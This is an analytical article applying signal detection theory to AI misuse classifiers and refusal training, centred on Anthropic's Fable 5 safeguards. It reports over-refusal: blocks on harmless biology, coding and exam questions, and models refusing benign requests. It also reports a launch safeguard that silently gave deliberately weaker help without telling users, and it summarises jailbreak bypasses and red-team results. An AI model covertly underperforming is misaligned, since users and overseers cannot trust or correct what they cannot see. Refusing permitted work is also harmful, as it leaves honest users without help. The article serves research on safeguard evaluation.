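# Does hardening a model against manipulation make it stricter with honest inputs?

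## What it means for an overseer to become stricter with honest inputs

Many systems accept or reject what people send. Spam filters do this with email, fraud software with payments, and safety classifiers with questions to a language model. Human moderators and examiners do it too. People try to trick all of these, and builders usually respond by making the system harder to trick. The worry is that the same change also turns away people who were not trying to trick anyone.

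In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic made its safeguards stricter with honest requests while hardening them against manipulation. Its language model Claude Fable 5 is protected by classifiers, smaller models that block requests that look like help with a cyberattack. Researchers at Amazon found a way past them, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A programmer with an ordinary bug may therefore get an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5's filters have stopped even simpler requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to a less capable model, though the same question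 later received a normal answer.

Different fields use the same words for opposite errors, so this section begins with definitions. *Hardening* is any training, tuning or added filter meant to make a system harder to manipulate. An *overseer* is the model, classifier or person whose verdict on an input decides what happens next, such as whether a question gets an answer or a worker gets paid. An *honest input* carries no intent to manipulate, and the overseer should accept it. Rejecting an honest input is a *false alarm*, and accepting a manipulative one is a *miss*. The *catch rate* is the share of manipulative inputs that the overseer rejects.

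"False positive" can refer to opposite mistakes in this area. Anthropic uses it for a harmless request that is blocked, while papers on AI judges (models that grade answers) often use it for a wrong answer that the judge accepted. A reader who misses the difference can mistake a lenient judge for a strict one. "False alarm" can cause the same confusion. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, treat "true" as the positive verdict on a news item, so their false alarm is a fake story that a reader believes, which an overseer guarding against fake news would count as a miss.

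Higham and colleagues also explain why a high catch rate proves little by itself. An overseer that rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. In one experiment they discuss, people watched a short video about a manipulative technique and then got better at naming the technique in statements that used it. The test included no statements free of manipulation, so it could not show whether viewers had learned to recognise the technique or had started seeing manipulation everywhere.

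### Suspicion scores and a threshold

Signal detection theory separates those two possibilities. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with a walk on a foggy night. You hear something like footsteps and half see a shape. The theory supposes that you combine all this into a single number, the strength of the evidence that someone is there. The number tends to be higher when someone is there, but it varies between occasions because fog and hearing vary. You conclude that someone is there when the number passes some level.

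For an overseer, the number is a suspicion score. Manipulative inputs score higher on average than honest ones. But some honest inputs look odd, such as a novelist's question about how a poison works or a plane ticket bought at three in the morning from a foreign country, and a well-disguised manipulative input can look ordinary. A graph of the scores therefore shows two overlapping bell curves. The overseer rejects every input that scores above its *threshold*, so a threshold anywhere in the overlap will reject some honest inputs and accept some manipulative ones.

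Suppose that scores for honest inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that scores for manipulative inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. If the overseer rejects inputs that score above a threshold of 1.5, it catches 69% of manipulative inputs and rejects 6.7% of honest ones.

To catch more manipulative inputs, the overseer's builders could lower the threshold to 1.0, which raises the catch rate to 84% and the false-alarm rate to 15.9%. The overseer then rejects inputs on less evidence, but it is no better at telling the cases apart. The builders could instead improve the evidence, perhaps with better training examples or more context about the user, so that manipulative scores centre on 3 while honest scores stay where they were. With the threshold at 2, this overseer also catches 84% but falsely rejects only 2.3% of honest inputs.

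The gap looks larger in absolute numbers. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are manipulative, there are 100 manipulative inputs and 9,900 honest ones.

| Overseer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Manipulative inputs caught (of 100) | Honest inputs rejected (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change (threshold 1.5) | 69% | 6.7% | 69 | 661 |
| Lower threshold (1.0) | 84% | 15.9% | 84 | 1,571 |
| Better evidence (threshold 2) | 84% | 2.3% | 84 | 225 |

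Lowering the threshold and improving the evidence each catch 84 manipulative inputs. The overseer rejects 1,571 honest inputs with the lower threshold but 225 with the better evidence, which is fewer than it rejected before either change. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) state in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the only way to catch more while raising fewer false alarms is to reduce the overlap between the curves.

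### The ROC curve, d' and c

Each threshold gives the overseer a false-alarm rate and a catch rate. Plotting the catch rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives the *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic"). Changing the threshold moves the overseer along its curve, and only a change in the overlap puts it on a different curve.

The area under the curve measures *discrimination*, which is how well the overseer tells honest inputs from manipulative ones, regardless of its threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen manipulative input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, the area rises from 0.92 to 0.98 when the evidence improves.

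When both bell curves have the same spread, two numbers describe the overseer completely, and both follow from its catch rate and its false-alarm rate. The calculation needs the function z, which turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 84% of a bell curve lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1. The measure of discrimination is

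d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

which is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The measure of *response bias*, the overseer's general leaning towards one verdict, is

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

which is the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means that the overseer leans towards accepting and a negative c that it leans towards rejecting. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning.

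In the example, the original overseer has a d' of 2 and a c of 0.5. Lowering the threshold lowers c to 0 and leaves d' at 2. Improving the evidence raises d' to 3 and leaves c at 0.5. In that case the threshold rises from 1.5 to 2, but the midpoint between the curves rises by the same amount, so the overseer's bias towards acceptance is unchanged.

Everyday measures of success, such as accuracy, mix how well people tell two things apart with how readily they say "yes". Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares two people on a memory test. One correctly recognises 84% of the faces seen earlier and wrongly "recognises" 16% of new ones. The other scores 98% and 50%. Both have a d' of 2, meaning they distinguish old faces from new equally well, and they differ only in how readily they say "yes". But their accuracy, averaged over old and new faces, is 84% and 74%, which makes the first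 person's memory appear better.

The same separation has cleared up disputes in several professions. Radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed that colleagues read the same X-ray differently, which happened partly because they had different thresholds. Stanislaw and Todorov report that, in jury research, instructions about the meaning of "reasonable doubt" change how willing jurors are to convict but do not make them better at telling the guilty from the innocent.

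Instructions to language models seem to work in a similar way. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Some prompts vaguely named a priority such as safety. Others stated explicit conditions, and the most detailed also gave a default for doubtful cases, such as refusing when unsure. From the vaguest prompts to the most detailed, average c fell from 0.506 to 0.363, while d' barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. For a single overseer with those average values, the catch rate would rise from about 75% to 80% and the false-alarm rate from about 4.6% to 5.8%. In all 13 models, prompts that stressed refusing produced a lower c than prompts that stressed answering.

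The exact figures are uncertain, partly because the three most advanced models saw only 28 to 30 requests each. Another language model sorted the responses into refusals and other behaviours, and it agreed with a human rater on 69% of a sample of 105. Unsafe requests are also not always manipulative, since many people ask for dangerous things openly. The direction of the results is still consistent, and it matters because rewriting the instructions is one of the easiest ways to harden a model. The large differences in d' were between models.

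*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that assesses damaged buildings from images, calls a change a pure shift of threshold when c moves by more than 0.10 and d' by no more than 0.10. The effect of clearer prompts in Gupta and Tanwisuth's data would meet this definition. But the cut-off is a convention, and a small test set can produce differences of that size by chance.

### The threshold that costs least

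Whether a lower threshold is a mistake depends on how common manipulation is and how harmful each kind of error is.

Consider an input with a particular suspicion score. If the overseer rejects it, the expected cost is the probability that the input is honest times the cost of a false alarm. If the overseer accepts it, the expected cost is the probability that the input is manipulative times the cost of a miss. Rejecting is the better choice when accepting would cost more. Landy works through the algebra, using Bayes' rule to separate what the score reveals from what was known beforehand, and in the terms used for overseers the result is this:

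Reject when the likelihood ratio exceeds (honest share / manipulative share) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

The *likelihood ratio* at that score is the height of the manipulative curve divided by the height of the honest curve. It measures how many times more probable the score is for a manipulative input than for an honest one.

In the example with a d' of 2, the curves cross at a score of 1.0, so the likelihood ratio there is 1. At 1% manipulative inputs, the honest share is 99 times the manipulative share, so 1.0 is the best threshold only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The original threshold of 1.5, where the likelihood ratio is about 2.7, is best only if a miss is about 36 times as bad. If the two errors are equally bad, the best threshold is about 3.3, where the overseer catches only about 10 of the 100 manipulative inputs and rejects about 5 honest ones.

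As the threshold falls, more honest inputs are rejected for each extra manipulative input caught. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1.0 catches 15 more manipulative inputs and rejects 909 more honest ones, an average of about 61 honest inputs per extra catch. The ratio rises from about 36 for the first extra catches to about 99 for the last ones.

Whether a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm depends on the job. That ratio would be odd for a mail filter, since an extra advertisement in the inbox is a smaller nuisance than a lost job offer. In Landy's example of an airport baggage screener, a miss is far worse than a false alarm, because it can mean a bomb on a plane rather than a searched suitcase and an annoyed passenger. The enormous harm a miss could do is a reason for a low threshold, but the extreme rarity of bombs is a reason for a high one. Landy adds that people are bad at finding the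 right setting when the thing they are looking for is very rare. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* applies the same reasoning about the harm from a miss to biology. Because the consequences of misuse could be catastrophic, the company accepts that some users will have requests blocked.

The rule can also justify a change in strictness over time. If an attack campaign raises the manipulative share from 1% to 10%, honest inputs outnumber manipulative ones by only 9 to 1, and a threshold of 1.0 makes sense if a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm. An overseer that rejects more honest inputs during the campaign may therefore be working as it should.

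Better discrimination also changes the best threshold. Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. With a d' of 2, the best threshold is 1.0, where the overseer catches 84% of manipulative inputs and rejects 15.9% of honest ones. With a d' of 3, the best threshold is 1.5, where it catches 93% and rejects 6.7%. The improvement is large enough for the builders to catch more manipulation while rejecting fewer honest inputs.

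### Prevalence and the acceptance rate

Writers use "base rate" for two largely unrelated quantities. One is *prevalence*, the share of all inputs that are manipulative, which is 1% in the example. The other is the *acceptance rate*, the share of honest inputs that an overseer ordinarily accepts. It equals 100% minus the false-alarm rate, which gives 93.3% at threshold 1.5 and 84.1% at threshold 1.0.

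If manipulative inputs become twice as common and nobody adjusts the overseer, an honest user's chance of rejection stays the same, but the share of rejections that are correct changes. At threshold 1.0, 84% of rejections are correct when half of all inputs are manipulative. When only 1% are manipulative, the same overseer, with the same d' and c, is correct in about one in twenty rejections (84 of 1,655).

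This is why accuracy on a test set can mislead. Suppose the test contains nine manipulative inputs for every honest one, which is not unusual for a test designed to try out attacks. Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 1.0 then raises accuracy from 72% to 84%, and the hardening looks like a success. On real traffic where 1% of inputs are manipulative, the same change lowers accuracy from 93% to 84%. *FearCaut-Qwen* describes the same problem in its own field. If many buildings in a benchmark deserve the most serious label, a model can raise its scores just by applying that label more readily.

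The mix in the training data can do similar damage before any test takes place. If builders tune an overseer on equal numbers of honest and manipulative inputs and weight both kinds of error equally, the threshold that produces the fewest errors is 1.0. With the same weighting, the best threshold is 3.3 when only 1% of inputs are manipulative. Unless someone corrects for the difference, the builders will unintentionally deploy an overseer that is far too strict.

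### Threshold or lost discrimination

For any kind of hardening, the question is whether it raises the false-alarm rate and, if so, whether the cause is a lower threshold or worse discrimination.

We cannot answer the second part from the false-alarm rate alone. Lowering the threshold in the example raised the rate from 6.7% to 15.9%. Suppose instead that hardening had taught the overseer to react to the wrong features, such as alarming words that honest people also use, and that d' had dropped from 2 to 1 while c stayed at 0.5. The false-alarm rate would again be 15.9%, but the catch rate would have fallen from 69% to 50%. Honest users would notice no difference between the two cases, but the builders would face different problems. They could raise a threshold that was too low in an afternoon, though the overseer would then miss some manipulation, whereas no threshold setting would restore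 the lost discrimination.

Both changes can also happen together, which makes each harder to see. An overseer whose d' rises from 2 to 3 while its threshold drops to 1.0 catches 98% of manipulative inputs but still falsely rejects 15.9% of honest ones. It has become better at telling the two apart and also stricter with honest inputs. Its builders could accept most of the honest inputs it now rejects by raising the threshold. How far d' can rise depends partly on how well manipulators can imitate honest users.

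The formula for d' assumes that the two curves have equal spread, but manipulative inputs may well be more varied, ranging from crude attempts to careful disguises. Suppose their scores have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. The formula then gives a d' of 1.75 at a threshold of 1.5, and a d' of 1.5 at a threshold of 1.0. An evaluator who measured once before the hardening and once after it would report a loss of discrimination, even though only the threshold had changed. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that accept-or-reject verdicts at a single threshold cannot reveal this problem. Graded scores can reveal it, because each level of confidence serves as another threshold and adds another point to the ROC curve. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies this method to language models and notes that the area under the curve requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

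## Misuse classifiers that block harmless requests on purpose

Hardening most directly makes a system stricter with honest inputs when its builders deliberately lower the threshold for blocking requests. They accept blocking some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. Companies that offer powerful language models do this with misuse classifiers, and Anthropic has described its choices for Claude Fable 5 in some detail.

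A misuse classifier runs beside the main model and scores the user's request, the answer as the main model produces it, or both. If the score passes a threshold, the system either refuses or sends the request to a weaker model, called a *fallback*. This choice affects how much a false alarm harms the user. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes both outcomes for Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests, while developers who used the API got no answer unless they had set up a fallback.

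After a classifier triggers a fallback to a weaker model, that model handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Switching back can set off the classifier again because the original request is still in the conversation. The checks also cover files, web search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can cause a block.

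### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). The classifiers fired in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of security partners.

In biology and chemistry, Anthropic barely tried to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. It sent most requests on these subjects to Opus 4.8. Its earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but the new model could help with real laboratory research, and Anthropic was no longer sure that a narrow block was enough. It later said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Other users therefore got the new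 model sooner, but biologists couldn't use it for most of their requests in the field. Anthropic's guide for developers describes the safeguards as "tuned first for robustness".

The results against manipulation were good. An external bug bounty ran for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. One outside tester sent harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. All of these results measure how well manipulation was caught, so an overseer that rejected everything would have done at least as well.

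One safeguard at first made Fable 5 give deliberately weaker help with building frontier language models, without telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticised this at launch and added on 11 June that Anthropic had switched to a classifier like those for the other subjects. The change matters for measuring false alarms as well as for trust, because users who don't know that a safeguard has fired can't report the mistake, and outside testers can't count it.

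### The safety margin

The US government placed export controls on both models on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. When it announced their return on 30 June, Anthropic explained that the classifiers were so strict because it had set them to fire on some requests it knew were probably harmless. The company calls these requests a *safety margin*, and it had made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

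The margin is a range of suspicion scores just below the level at which a request looks doubtful. Placing the threshold at the bottom of this range reduces ordinary misses, as any lower threshold would. It also offers some protection against disguise, because a harmful request whose score is slightly lowered by a jailbreak may land in the margin, where the classifier still blocks it.

If manipulators in the previous section's example find a disguise that lowers all their scores by 0.5, their scores centre on 1.5 instead of 2. With the threshold at 1.5, the catch rate then drops from 69% to 50%. Lowering the threshold to 1.0 brings the catch rate back to 69%, but it also raises the false-alarm rate from 6.7% to 15.9%, because honest scores have not moved.

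Anthropic believed that the jailbreaks reported so far had only reached into the buffer or slightly beyond it. The bypass found at Amazon, which prompted the government's action, had led Fable 5 to do work that the company considered routine and defensive. Less capable models could find the same software flaws. The classifier retrained after the bypass therefore mostly reinforced the buffer. This can still be sensible, since a buffer protects less when there are known ways around it. But by the company's own description, the retraining prevented little direct harm, and it caused more false alarms for programmers.

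Anthropic published a catch rate of over 99% for the one technique the classifier was trained to block, but gave no figure for the increase in flagged coding requests. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can calculate d' or c, or tell how much of the change came from a lower threshold.

### The August rewrite

On 7 August Anthropic reported that its biology classifier now blocked far fewer requests. It had rewritten the classifier's *constitution*, the written rules about which content to block, and added detailed exceptions for harmless uses. After consulting experts inside and outside the company, it built new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, fallbacks on biology fell by about 85% across its products. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework would now usually reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular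 design would still go to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

The company said much less about misses. It had checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends, but it published no miss rate from before or after the change.

An 85% drop in false alarms can come from raising the threshold or from using better evidence. In the example, raising the threshold from 1.0 to 2.0 cuts false alarms from 15.9% to 2.3%, a fall of 86%, but also lowers the catch rate from 84% to 50%. Better evidence can reduce false alarms by the same amount without lowering the catch rate. Anthropic describes some of both, saying that the classifier is better at subtle distinctions and that its boundary has moved to allow more.

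My reading would be wrong if it implied that half of the dangerous requests now get through.

The launch classifier blocked nearly all biology requests, so it must have missed very few harmful ones, and a narrower classifier is unlikely to miss fewer. But many of the blocked requests carried almost no risk. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned test from June, recorded a block on a school exam question about natural selection in giraffes. Allowing such questions would add almost no misses, so the narrower classifier may miss only slightly more than the original. Only a published miss rate could show the size of the increase.

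Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says it keeps strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with beneficial uses in those fields can apply for Mythos instead. Three weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, which he runs, had paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, says the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. In June the company had preferred an overly broad classifier to a delay. It has now chosen the delay, which spares honest users the false alarms of a hastily built filter but keeps the new model from all of them for now.

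### Two systems at the same refusal rate

Anthropic's research on *constitutional classifiers*, which learn from examples generated from a written constitution, includes figures for both kinds of error. The first version, described by Sharma and colleagues in early 2025, added refusals on 0.38% of real user requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.05% for a newer system that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That figure was measured in December 2025 by running the classifiers on live traffic without letting their verdicts affect users.

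The researchers also paid people to attack four versions. Attackers looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions, and a strategy that worked on more than five counted as a serious vulnerability.

| System | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attack queries | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
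| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 |
| Two-stage screening | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 28 |
| Two-stage screening with a probe | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 |

The first row shows a rebuilt version of the 2025 design, which refused only 0.073% of traffic. More than nine-tenths of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% therefore appeared before any of the new designs were introduced. A higher threshold, different underlying models or different traffic could each explain part of it, so the fall alone is weak evidence that the classifiers got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

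The comparison between the first two rows is more informative because neither system can look better merely by refusing more. The researchers set the thresholds of both systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Nearly all of these conversations are presumably harmless, so the two systems had about the same false-alarm rate on them. On a graph of ROC curves, both therefore sit on the same vertical line, and if one catches more manipulation, it must be on a higher curve. Since z(0.001) is about −3.09, d' equals z(catch rate) + 3.09 for both systems, so their d' can differ only if their catch rates do.

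On real traffic, the system that judged whole exchanges refused about half as often as the other system. Attackers also found serious vulnerabilities in it at about half the rate. If both results hold, it is better at telling harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

But 13 vulnerabilities against 2 is weak evidence that the exchange classifier is harder to break. It received only about 25% of the queries (226,000 of 921,000). If the two systems were equally hard to break, we would expect about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities to be in the exchange classifier, and there would be two or fewer about a quarter of the time by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the older design's vulnerability rate divided by the exchange classifier's runs from about 0.5 to 19, so the older design could even be the harder one to break.

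Even this calculation is generous, because it treats queries as independent attempts, while one skilled attacker can send thousands of related queries and a single insight may produce several vulnerabilities. The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifier matters much more than the model.

Together, the three newer systems had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If the underlying rates were equal, a split at least this favourable to the newer systems would occur about 4.5% of the time. However, the payments, some of the questions and the underlying models changed between rounds, so the designs may not account for all of the improvement. The table also leaves out universal jailbreaks that expert attackers outside the paid programme found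 for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Overall, the results suggest that the newer systems discriminate better, but don't show precisely how much better.

### Judging the exchange, and screening in two stages

The older design used one classifier for the request and another for the answer alone. An exchange classifier checks the request, then checks the answer in small batches as the model generates it, each time together with the conversation so far, which gives it more evidence than the answer alone. A passage about doses is ordinary after a question about a child's fever medicine, but a classifier that receives only the passage lacks that context. To catch the same share of harmful answers, the answer-only classifier would need a lower threshold and would block more harmless ones.

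The drawback was a 50% increase in computation. Two-stage screening reduces this by running a lightweight classifier on everything and a more accurate one, which needs more computation, only on what the first flags. A false alarm at the first stage only leads to a second check, so the builders can set the first threshold very low. In the last system in the table, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05%. If the first stage had refused everything it flagged, about a hundred times as many exchanges would have been refused.

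The second stage can't catch a harmful exchange that the first one lets through, which is another reason to set the first threshold low. Two-stage screening barely lowered refusals compared with running the exchange classifier on everything (0.036% against 0.038%). Its main benefit is that it saves enough compute for builders to use an accurate classifier on the doubtful cases, instead of relying on a lightweight one for everything.

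The first stage of the last system is a *probe*, a simple formula that calculates a suspicion score from the main model's internal activity. It adds very little computation because it reuses what the main model has already computed. But it produces a score for every token (a word or piece of a word), and a single high score could block the rest of a harmless answer. The researchers therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training and penalised confident alarms on harmless text especially heavily. With refusals on WildChat fixed at 0.1%, the probe stopped more attacks with both techniques than with either alone.

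For escalated exchanges, the system combines the probe's score with the second classifier's. Combining helps most when the two make different mistakes. If two scores each have a d' of 2 and their errors have a correlation of r, their average has a d' of 2 × √(2 / (1 + r)). This is only 2.05 with a correlation of 0.9, but 2.48 with a correlation of 0.3. At a catch rate of 84%, the false-alarm rate would be 15.9% for one score alone, 14.7% for the average with a correlation of 0.9, and 6.9% with a correlation of 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. The combination also stopped more attacks than a pair of separate classifiers that needed more compute. They chose the weights using the test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights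 did nearly as well.

### Rates per session, per request and per group

Fable 5's classifiers fired in under 5% of sessions, and the newer constitutional classifiers refused 0.05% of requests. These rates can't be compared directly as measures of strictness, because the classifiers cover different subjects and a session counts as affected if any request in it causes a fallback. If each request has a 0.25% chance of a fallback and a session contains 20 independent requests, about 4.9% of sessions will have at least one.

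Both rates are also averages over everyone, so they can be low even if the classifier fires often for a small group. Suppose that biologists account for 4% of sessions and that the classifier fires in all of theirs and in 0.5% of other people's. The overall rate is about 4.5%, still under 5%. Similarly, if one request in a thousand comes from a virologist, the classifier could block half of those requests without exceeding an average of 0.05%.

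Tests at Fable 5's launch found that the blocks were concentrated in certain subjects. One unsigned test gave the model 120 harmless exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifiers blocked 43 of them, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered them all. They blocked none of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but all 15 in school biology and 11 of 15 in virology. With so few questions, the gap between school biology and virology could be chance, but there is no sign that the classifiers treated elementary biology as safer than virology. This is what one would expect if they blocked biology as a whole.

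*Claude's Benchmark Problems* collected results from professional evaluators. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index. Vals AI, another tester, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. It scored Fable 5 both with the fallback model's answers and with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, so the classifiers must have diverted more than 37% of those questions.

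The type of question matters as well as the subject. The unsigned test found no blocks on 15 textbook questions about computer security, while Vals AI found almost nothing but blocks in the same field. Two systems with the same average refusal rate can also differ in which harmless requests they block. Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, although each system refused 0.1% of WildChat.

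By September 2026, Anthropic listed biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, on the same help page that advised against using Fable 5 for professional biology research. These statements are compatible because Anthropic counts a false positive only when a classifier fires on content that the company's rules allow. The rules block toxicology, so when an honest toxicologist asks a question and gets the weaker model, Anthropic counts that as a correct decision, even though it is a false alarm for the toxicologist.

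## Refusal training that learns the wrong cues

Anthropic chose to block most biology questions, so it knew roughly which honest users would be affected. Developers who train a language model itself to refuse harmful requests can cause similar false alarms unintentionally. Their training data pair harmful requests with refusals, but those requests share ordinary words and phrases as well as harmful intent, and the data don't show which of these is the reason to refuse. A model that refuses anything containing "blow up" may fit the data about as well as one that refuses plans to destroy a house.

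Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on ordinary instructions plus 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. The model then refused to explain how to blow up a house, but it also refused to explain how to blow up a balloon and advised caution when handling balloons.

*Over-refusal* is the usual name for a language model's refusal of a harmless request. When wrong cues cause it, some honest inputs get higher suspicion scores than they should, so the curves for honest and harmful inputs overlap more than necessary. Raising the threshold would stop the model from refusing the balloon question, but it would also let some harmful requests through.

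### Refusal triggers

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tried to isolate the harmless cues. They had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request, then rewrite the request to keep those events and drop the harm. They call the rewritten requests *refusal triggers*. For example, a request for how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office became a request for how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". If GPT-4o would not answer a rewritten request, the researchers generated another. GPT-4o also wrote three paraphrases of each trigger, each further from it than the last. The furthest left out details such as the filing cabinet.

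The researchers then trained models on the original harmful requests and counted how often the models refused the triggers. A version of Llama 3 that had lost most of its refusals refused 3.6% of the triggers before training. After training with a weight of 0.2 on refusals and 0.8 on helpful answers, it refused 71% of the triggers and 45% of the most distant paraphrases. Refusal therefore spread well beyond the training requests, though it weakened with distance from them.

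Some of the evidence is weaker. When training put all the weight on refusals, the model refused 100% of the triggers and 96% of the distant paraphrases, but a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse everything. Llama 2 also refused triggers more often than distant paraphrases before this training (22% against 3%). Training with the 0.2 weight added 45 percentage points for the triggers and 29 for the paraphrases, so only 16 points of the final gap came from the training.

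Xue and colleagues also compared hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. For each question in Koala, a collection of ordinary user questions, they found the triggers with the most similar hidden states. The questions the model refused were closer to the triggers than the questions it answered were. This fits their explanation, but triggers resemble the harmful requests they came from, so the refused questions may have been close to those requests too. The comparison cannot show which similarity led to the refusals.

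Kim and Kim tested individual words more directly. They trained five copies of a model on the same harmful requests. For each copy, the training responses opened with a refusal sentence only if the request contained one chosen word, such as "shoot". The other responses explained the danger without that sentence. The copy trained with "shoot" refusals answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", while the other four answered 88% to 90%. "Drug", "kill" and "steal" showed the same pattern. The result for "money" is less clear, because compliance on money questions fell from 60% to 36% in its own copy and to 42% in the other four. Each word had only 50 test questions, so the pattern across words is more convincing than any single drop.

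Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer a mathematical account of how refusal spreads. Training on one prompt changes the model's parameters, which also changes its response to other prompts. To a first approximation,

ΔP(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

where x is the training prompt, x′ is another prompt and K measures how similarly the model's outputs for the two depend on its parameters. The researchers estimated K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary prompts. It stayed high between harmful prompts and lookalikes throughout safety training. Standard training therefore did little to pull them apart, and each lesson in refusing one group carried over to the other.

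### Training on the triggers

Developers usually mix refusals with ordinary instructions and helpful answers to keep the model useful. Xue and colleagues argue that this protects the wrong requests from refusal, since generic instructions look nothing like the triggers. They replaced about 22,000 instructions from Alpaca, a public training set, with 248 trigger requests paired with helpful answers. The table shows the results for the Llama 3 version.

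| Test | Before refusal training | With Alpaca | With triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless JailbreakBench requests refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Koala questions refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Harmful JailbreakBench requests answered | 80% | 0% | 3% |
| Harmful SorryBench requests answered | 86% | 1% | 8% |

JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests and a matching set of harmless ones, so we can roughly calculate d', which measures how well the model tells them apart. It is about 0.8 with Alpaca, counting the zero misses as half a miss, and 1.7 with triggers. The repair therefore improved discrimination as well as raising the threshold for refusal. Xue and colleagues write that refusals fell below their starting level, but their figures show that on all five harmless test sets this model still refused more often than before training.

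The benefit may also be smaller in practice, because a model that refuses 96% of school mathematics problems has had unusually harsh training. Lu and colleagues trained three models on a mix of 20,000 Alpaca instructions and 1,000 refusals. The models refused 21% to 34% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones in one test, and 28% to 66% in another. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, the Alpaca version refused 67% of harmless JailbreakBench requests and the trigger version refused 18%. Both still refused at least 95% of the harmful requests.

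How often the model refuses depends on how closely the helpful examples match the training data. When the researchers built these examples from more distant paraphrases, refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55–60%, and the model answered about 4% of harmful SorryBench requests, down from 8%.

### Safe prompts that look unsafe

*XSTest* (2023) introduced the best-known test for this problem. It has 250 hand-written safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. *XSTest* attributes the refusals of safe prompts to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models react too strongly to certain words.

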